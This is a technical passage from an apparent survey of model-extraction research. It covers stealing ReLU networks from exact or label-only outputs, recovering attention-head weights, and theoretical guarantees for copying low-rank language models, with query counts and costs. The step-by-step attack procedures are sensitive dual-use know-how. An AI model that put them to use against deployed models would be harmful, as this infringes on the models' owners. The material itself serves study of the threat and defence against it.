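Accuracy and fidelity can also rank attacks differently. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared six attacks on language models, each with 1,000 queries. The copy whose answers were most similar to the target's wasn't the most accurate, and another copy had nearly the best accuracy despite having the least similar answers.

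A copy can pass an accuracy test without having learned much from the target. Shafran and colleagues gave an adversary part of the target's CIFAR-10 training images and had the target label them. The copy reached 79.2% accuracy with 10% of the images and 92.1% with 50%, compared with 95.5% for the target. Models trained on the same images with the correct labels, without querying the target, did about as well, so most of the copy's success came from having the target's training images.

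Papers that use accuracy as evidence of theft should include this control, because an adversary with enough labelled data may not need to steal the model. The finding doesn't extend to fidelity, because a copy can't learn the target's mistakes from correct labels. An adversary who wants to reproduce those mistakes still has to query the target.

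## What is proved for neural networks and language models

Testing a finished copy shows only how accurate that copy is. An adversary who wants to guarantee a good copy before the attack begins needs a theorem about a whole class of models. For neural networks, the main obstacle to such theorems is usually computing time rather than the number of queries.

### Few queries but too much computing

Suppose a server accepts only strings of bits, and its network computes one bit of a cipher's output under a secret 128-bit key. The adversary knows the cipher but not the key, so the hypothesis class has 2^128 members. The formula for finite classes shows that 9,333 random queries, which cost 93 cents, are enough for ε = δ = 0.01. With probability at least 99%, every key that fits all the answers gives a copy with an error of at most 1%. But the adversary still has to find such a key, and no feasible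 computation can do that if the cipher is secure. Choosing the queries doesn't help, because a secure cipher withstands chosen-plaintext attacks.

A ReLU network of moderate size can compute anything a small digital circuit can, including a cipher. So if secure ciphers exist, no efficient attack can copy every neural network. Servedio calls such functions inherently unpredictable and notes that the proofs need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. A theorem guaranteeing that networks can be copied must therefore exclude these functions or allow the adversary exponential time.

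Other targets are hard only for an adversary who can't choose the queries. An adversary can find the secret positions in a noisy parity rule by comparing the answers to well-chosen pairs of inputs, but researchers widely believe that no feasible algorithm can find them from random examples. Even very simple language models can contain this problem, so the theorems about them let the adversary choose queries.

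### ReLU networks with exact outputs

Suppose a ReLU unit in the first layer of a network computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. The unit outputs zero on one side of the line 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 = 0, and on the other side it adds a multiple of 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 to the network's output. The slope of the output therefore changes by a multiple of (3, −2) at the line, which reveals the unit's weights up to a scale factor. The adversary finds such changes by searching along lines through the input space. Once the first layer is known, the adversary can compute the second layer's inputs and repeat the procedure there.

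An attacker can't tell from the change in slope which side of the line the unit is active on, so the sign of its weights remains unknown. Trying every combination of signs in a layer of n units can take 2^n attempts. The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues had this problem. It still copied a network with 100,000 parameters using about three million queries and less than an hour of computing, but in practice it couldn't recover layers beyond the third in deeper networks.

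In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found the signs in polynomial time, assuming that the adversary had already recovered the weights apart from their signs. *Navigating the Deep* identified two reasons why recovering those weights failed in deep networks. The adversary often had too few independent equations for a unit's weights, and mistook some changes in slope from later layers for changes from the layer under attack. Fixing both problems and combining two ways of finding signs gave the first complete polynomial-time attack, which recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight units.

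The adversary must know the architecture, be able to send any input, and receive the raw output in 64-bit arithmetic. The polynomial bound limits how long the attack runs but doesn't guarantee that it succeeds. The paper tested only three networks, so the result has no PAC-style delta for a class of networks.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reviews theorems for classes of shallow ReLU networks with numerical outputs. The stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions. Milli and colleagues (2019) require that no hidden unit's weight vector be a linear combination of the others. Daniely and Granot (2023) recover the parameters exactly under milder conditions, which rule out special coincidences among the weights. Chen and colleagues (2021) assume almost nothing about the weights but guarantee only an approximate copy, with error measured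 on Gaussian inputs.

### ReLU networks with labels only

If the server returns only yes or no, the adversary learns whether the network's output is positive. Multiplying the output by a positive constant doesn't change any label, so the adversary can at best recover the output up to such a constant. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first attack that achieves this in theory.

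While the same units stay active, the output is a linear function of the input, and the decision boundary is flat. The adversary finds a boundary point by binary search between an input labeled yes and one labeled no, then finds d − 1 more nearby, where d is the number of input features. These points determine the direction of that flat piece. In a network with one hidden layer, the adversary can learn a unit's weights from a piece on which only that unit is active.

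But n units can be on or off in up to 2^n combinations, and the adversary can't see which combination produced a given piece. The attack therefore collects on the order of 2^n pieces, which takes about

d × 2^n × log₂(1/p)

queries, where p is the precision of the binary search. The adversary then has to work out which pieces belong to which units. With k hidden layers, that takes on the order of n × 2^(n² + n + k) steps.

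The table applies these formulas to a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer, for p = 10⁻¹⁴. The query count includes a factor of 8 because the experiments used 8 × 2^n starting points. The table also gives costs at Amazon's price.

| Hidden units | Queries | Cost | Computing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 million | $117 | 256 |
| 4 | 4.7 million | $467 | 8.4 million |
| 10 | 299 million | $30,000 | 3 × 10³⁴ |
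| 20 | 306 billion | $31 million | 10¹²⁸ |

The estimate for two units is close to the 1.3 million queries that Chen and colleagues needed for handwritten-digit classifiers. With ten units, a rich adversary could still pay for the queries, but processing the answers would take about 800 million years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second.

The experiments used networks with two to four hidden units. One had 100,489 parameters, but only because each of its four hidden units had 25,120 inputs. Copying it took 107 million queries, at a cost of about $10,700, and the worst-case error was about 0.0001 after rescaling. The attack can fail outright if there is no boundary point where a particular unit is the only active one in its layer. The paper leaves that case unsolved, so its method doesn't cover every network of a given size.

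A 2025 attack by Carlini and other researchers removed both exponentials. It uses points where the decision boundary bends because a unit switches on or off. In the first layer, the directions of the boundary on the two sides of a bend confine the unit's weight vector to a plane. Two bends caused by the same unit give two planes, and the weight vector lies along the line where they meet. The adversary therefore has to work out which bends come from the same unit. The researchers left this step out of their timings and estimated that a straightforward version would take weeks for a million bends.

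An August 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues (a different team from the 2024 one) made the grouping faster. One of its methods tests four boundary directions for each pair of bends, while the 2025 attack compared about twice as many vectors as the layer has inputs. Another method estimates a weight vector for each bend and groups the bends whose vectors are nearly parallel. For 2,000 bends, this took about a minute instead of 847 hours.

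The query counts remained large. On a network with four hidden layers of 64 units, recovering the first layer took 21 million labels and three minutes. The second took 1.8 billion labels and just over four hours, and the labels would cost about $182,000. The attack recovered 26 of the third layer's 64 units from 4.9 billion labels. These experiments recovered the weights only up to their signs. The paper also presents the first label-only attack on image classifiers with max pooling, in which each small patch of a layer passes on only its largest value. That attack recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small classifier, from 2.1 billion labels in under 13 hours.

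### Recovering an attention head

Language models are transformers, which combine feedforward networks with attention. An attention head takes a list of vectors x₁, …, x_N, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and computes a weighted average. Bhattamishra and colleagues study a head that turns this average into a single number. It has a secret d × d matrix W and a secret vector v. The score of each vector is

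s_i = x_iᵀ W x_N,

and the output is

f = α₁(x₁ · v) + … + α_N(x_N · v), with α_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_N)).

The adversary may send any list of vectors and receives the exact output. If v isn't zero, d + d² queries recover W and v exactly, with confidence 1.

The proof starts with lists of length one. A single vector always gets weight 1, so the output is x · v. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Sending e₁, …, e_d one at a time reveals the d entries of v.

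To find the entry W_ij, the adversary sends two vectors, e_i + e_j followed by e_j. Their scores differ by exactly W_ij, so the first vector gets the weight

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−W_ij)),

and the output is y = v_j + α v_i. The adversary already knows v, so this gives α = (y − v_j)/v_i and then W_ij = ln(α/(1 − α)). For example, if v_i = 0.5, v_j = 2 and the server returns 2.3, then α = 0.6 and W_ij = 0.405.

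If v_i is zero, the output doesn't depend on α. The adversary then replaces e_i with e_i + e_p, for some p where v_p isn't zero, gets W_ij + W_pj, and subtracts the known W_pj to find W_ij. Each of the d² entries therefore takes one query. If all of v is zero, the head always outputs zero and nobody can recover W, but a copy that always outputs zero matches the head exactly.

For d = 4,096, a typical width for a language model, the attack needs 16.8 million queries. In practice, W has a low rank r, often 128, because the model computes it as a product of two narrower matrices. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that on the order of r × d random queries are then enough. With r = 128, r × d is about 524,000, or 1/32 of d², but the bound also includes an unspecified constant factor. Each query reveals aᵀWb for two random vectors a and b. Among the matrices that fit all the results, a convex optimisation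 then finds the one with the smallest sum of singular values. The attack can fail if the random vectors are a bad sample, but the probability of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of queries.

The method extends to an attention head followed by a ReLU network without constant terms. If the adversary sends a list and then the same list with every sign reversed, the scores stay the same, and subtracting the two outputs cancels the effect of the ReLU units. This leaves a plain attention head, but each answer takes two queries. The adversary still needs a separate method to copy the ReLU network.

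### Attention with inexact answers and several heads

Small errors in the answers can ruin the exact attack. An error of 0.001 in α changes the estimate of W_ij by 0.004 when α is near 1/2, but by 0.69 between α = 0.998 and α = 0.999. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this in their noise theorem by scaling the queries so that α stays between 0.38 and 0.62.

The theorem assumes that every answer is within some τ of the correct value, and that repeating a query gives the same answer. The adversary must know an upper bound B, at least 2, on the size of W (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The length of v must be at most 1, and its nonzero entries must be at least μ in absolute value. Then d + d² queries recover W to within ε, again with confidence 1, if τ is at most about

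μ ε / (80 B² d).

With d = 64, B = 10, μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.00000002. A server that rounds its answers to seven decimal places falls outside the guarantee. If the server instead added fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, averaging the error down to that level would take about 250 billion repeats of each query. The theorem shows only what this attack requires, so a better attack might tolerate far more noise.

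Bhattamishra and colleagues also extend the attack to servers that return only the sign of the output, under stronger assumptions about v. The adversary rescales a query until the sign flips, uses bisection to find the exact point where it flips, and calculates W_ij from that point.

Transformers normally use several heads and add up their outputs, so no number of queries can identify their parameters in general. For example, if two heads have the same W and each has the vector 0.5b, changing the vectors to 0.9b and 0.1b leaves the output the same for every input. This doesn't rule out making a working copy, and Bhattamishra and colleagues leave that general problem open.

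None of this yet applies to a commercial language model. The proof requires input vectors such as e_i + e_j, but a text service converts each token into its own fixed vector. A real model also has many layers of attention. Attacks on production language models have so far recovered only parts of them, such as the last layer.

### Measuring the distance between language models

The theorems about whole language models avoid the problem of parameters by treating a model as a probability distribution over texts. They measure error by *total variation distance*. For two models P and Q, it is

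TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all texts x of |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the distance is 0.01 and 3% of the target's texts contain an insult, between 2% and 4% of the copy's do. Someone who sees one text, equally likely to have come from either model, can name its source correctly at most 50.5% of the time. With 100 independent texts from the same model, that limit rises to about 82%.

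The distance refers to whole texts, so a copy has to be much more accurate than that on each token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, prove that the distance between whole texts is at most the sum of the average errors at each token. Two models can generate texts of T tokens side by side, with shared randomness that makes their next tokens match as often as possible. If their next-token distributions are at distance ε_t on average at step t, the texts first differ at that step with probability at most ε_t. By the union bound, they differ anywhere with probability at most ε₁ + … + ε_T. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 for texts of 1,000 tokens this way requires an average error of at most 0.00001 per token.

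A small distance between the copy and the target guarantees little about any particular prompt. If the target would begin a text with a given prompt less than 1% of the time, the copy could continue that prompt completely differently and still be within 0.01 overall. Almost every prompt is far rarer than that. A customer who cares about answers to prompts needs the error measured on a distribution of prompts, as it is for classifiers.

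### Low-rank language models

In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) let the adversary make conditional queries, which send the beginning of a text and return a random continuation. They assume that the model has low rank. The definition of rank uses one table for each length of beginning, with a column for every possible beginning of that length and a row for every possible ending. Each entry is the probability of the ending given the beginning. The model has rank S if, in every table, some S columns are enough to express all the others as weighted sums.

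Hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model, meet this condition. Such a model moves at random among S hidden states and, at each step, produces a token with probabilities that depend on the state.

For any rank-S model that produces texts of T tokens from a vocabulary of O tokens, and any η (eta) between 0 and 1, Liu and Moitra prove that an algorithm outputs a copy with

TV(copy, target) ≤ η, with probability at least 1 − η.

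Both the number of queries and the running time are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. The theorem doesn't state the exponents, so it can't be used to calculate a query budget.

Here one parameter sets both error and confidence, as h did in Valiant's original definition. With η = 0.01, at least 99% of runs produce a copy within 0.01 of the target. An adversary who needs a failure probability of 0.00001 but only an error of 0.03 would have to set η to 0.00001, which requires far more accuracy than necessary.

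Repeating the attack can avoid this if the adversary can measure the distance between two copies. Suppose the adversary runs it five times with η = 0.01. The probability that three or more runs fail is at most about 0.00001. Otherwise, at least three copies are within 0.01 of the target, and so within 0.02 of each other. The adversary picks any copy that is within 0.02 of at least two others. At least one of these three copies is within 0.01 of the target, so the chosen copy is within 0.03 of it. This takes five times as many queries as a single run, and comparing the copies needs no further queries.

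The algorithm stores a small set of representative beginnings and expresses the distribution of continuations for any other beginning as a weighted sum of theirs. While generating text, it must update the weights after every token, and small errors could grow exponentially with the text's length. Liu and Moitra prevent this by solving an optimisation problem at each step that pulls the estimate back towards a valid distribution. An earlier algorithm worked only for models that met an extra condition called high fidelity.

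Modern language models don't have low rank in this sense. Golowich and colleagues point out that if we sample many beginnings from such a model, their likely continuations hardly overlap. For example, a story about one character continues with that character's name, while a story about another character doesn't. Each beginning then needs its own column, so the rank is at least the number of beginnings sampled.

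### Low logit rank

Golowich and colleagues apply rank to logits. They define a token's logit as the logarithm of its probability minus the average log probability over the vocabulary. Their table has a row for each beginning h and a column for each pair of a continuation f and a next token z. Each entry is the logit of z after h followed by f. A model has logit rank d if this table has rank at most d for every choice of beginnings and continuations. Even models of logit rank 2 can encode noisy parity, so random texts alone aren't enough for efficient learning.

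The adversary may send any sequence of tokens and receive the logits for the next token. The algorithm starts with a few test continuations and predicts the logits for new texts as weighted sums of known rows of logits. It checks these predictions on fresh samples from the target. If a prediction fails, it adds the continuation that exposed the failure to its tests and starts again. In a space of d dimensions, this can happen only about d times per position in the text, up to logarithmic factors. Once all checks pass, the copy can generate text without further queries.

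The main theorem allows the target to have low logit rank only approximately. Let ε_avg be the average absolute difference between the model's logits and the best suitable table of rank d. For texts of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the copy is within ε of the target in total variation distance with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of queries is

T¹³ d⁴ V⁴ / ε⁴.

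For texts of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound comes to about 5 × 10⁵¹ queries. The proof seems to need only a factor of V instead of V⁴, which would reduce the bound to about 4 × 10³⁷. Because the bound is polynomial, both figures are far smaller than the 10⁹⁴ possible texts, but no adversary could send even the smaller number of queries.

The condition on ε_avg is just as demanding. Again up to logarithmic factors, the theorem requires

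T³¹ d^9.5 V⁴ × ε_avg ≤ ε⁹.

The proof also requires ε_avg to shrink in proportion to δ, but the printed condition omits this factor. Even if we ignore every factor except the rank, ε_avg must be below d^(−9.5).

Golowich and colleagues measured this error on OLMo2-1b, an open language model, using 4,000 beginnings and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens. As the rank d rose from 5 to 500, the error fell roughly as d^(−0.1), so a hundredfold increase in rank reduced it by only about 37%. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times the rank.

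At d = 100, the theorem requires an error below 10⁻¹⁹, while d^(−0.1) is 0.63. Raising the rank widens the gap, because the permitted error falls much faster than the measured one. If the measured trend continues, the theorem therefore doesn't cover OLMo2-1b at any rank. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap and ask whether a better algorithm could remove the dependence on d. They still call their result the first complete learning guarantee for a plausible model of modern language models. The measurements do support the general shape of the assumption, since the error hardly changed with smaller samples of beginnings and continuations.

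They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a small model trained on children's stories. With rank 4,000, the copy produced mostly readable sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". The experiment shows that the method can produce something like language, but it doesn't measure how far the copy is from the target.

Many services return sampled tokens instead of logits. An adversary can estimate the logits by sampling repeatedly, but if the logits can range from −λ to λ, the number of samples needed grows as e^(2λ). For λ = 10, that factor is about 485 million. Some services let customers raise the temperature, which makes the token probabilities more even and removes the exponential factor. Whether an efficient attack exists without control of the temperature is an open problem.

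The table compares the guarantees. "Order" hides constant factors, and the last row also leaves out logarithms.

| Target | Answers | Main assumption | Error measure | Confidence | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ReLU network | Exact outputs | Known architecture | Relative output error | None stated | Polynomial |
| ReLU network, n units (2024) | Labels | Suitable boundary points exist | Output error after rescaling | None stated | Order d × 2^n × log(1/p) |
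| One attention head | Exact outputs | v is not zero | Parameters, exact | 1 | d + d² |
| One head of rank r | Exact outputs | v is not zero | Parameters, exact | Exponentially close to 1 | Order r × d |
| One head, inexact answers | Outputs within τ | Bounded parameters, tiny τ | Parameter distance | 1 | d + d² |
| Language model of rank S | Random continuations | Exact low rank | Total variation, η | 1 − η | Polynomial in S, O, T, 1/η |
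| Language model of logit rank d | Logits | Very small ε_avg | Total variation, ε | 1 − δ | T¹³ d⁴ V⁴ / ε⁴ |

### Distillation in practice

For the model copying that laboratories report, we could fill in only the columns for answers and queries. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges, which is a measure of the campaign's size, not of how closely any copy matched the original model.

Epsilon needs an error measure, and for language models this could be the total variation distance between the two models' answers on a stated set of prompts. Exact agreement would not work, because a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so even an identical copy would often disagree with the original. Samples alone can't establish the total variation distance for long answers, because nearly every long answer is unique and two sets of samples would hardly overlap even if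 the models were identical. Establishing it would require comparing the probabilities that both models give to the same texts.

The bounds for finite classes don't help either. Suppose the distiller trains a student model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each. Even for yes-or-no answers and a 10% error, the formula gives about 890 billion random queries, roughly 55,000 times the reported number. Distillation can work with far fewer because the student has usually learned most of what it needs from other data, and because each answer contains many tokens. The worst-case formula includes neither factor. It also applies only if some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the target exactly, which may be impossible when the student is smaller than the target.

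Stating a delta would require knowing the probability of success over repeated runs. The provider sees the queries but not the students trained on the answers, so it can't know how many training runs failed. The distiller could test a finished student on fresh problems with known answers and bound its error rate, but this would guarantee the student's accuracy rather than its agreement with the target.

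### When the weights are known

PAC-distillation, which Boix-Adserà defined in 2024, uses epsilon and delta as PAC learning does, but it assumes the distiller has the source model's weights, whereas a PAC learner sees only the source's labels on sample inputs.

This difference explains why on the order of log(1/δ)/ε sample inputs are enough when both classes are countable and the simpler class can match every source model as closely as desired. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 460 times a constant, however large the source model is. Customers of a closed service can't use this result because they don't have the weights. The model's owner does, as does anyone who downloads an open model or steals the files.

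The small sample bound doesn't provide an efficient algorithm, even with access to the weights. Boix-Adserà provides one for the special case of a neural network that computes the same function as a decision tree. The algorithm assumes that each intermediate step of the tree is a weighted sum of the network's internal values, and it finds the tree in polynomial time if the inputs are uniformly random bit strings.

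For a tree of size s on d features, the best earlier method that only queries the network takes time d² × s^(O(log log s)), up to logarithmic factors. This grows slightly faster than any polynomial in s. The best proven time bound for learning such trees from random examples is d^(O(log s)), and the learned tree may be much larger than the original.
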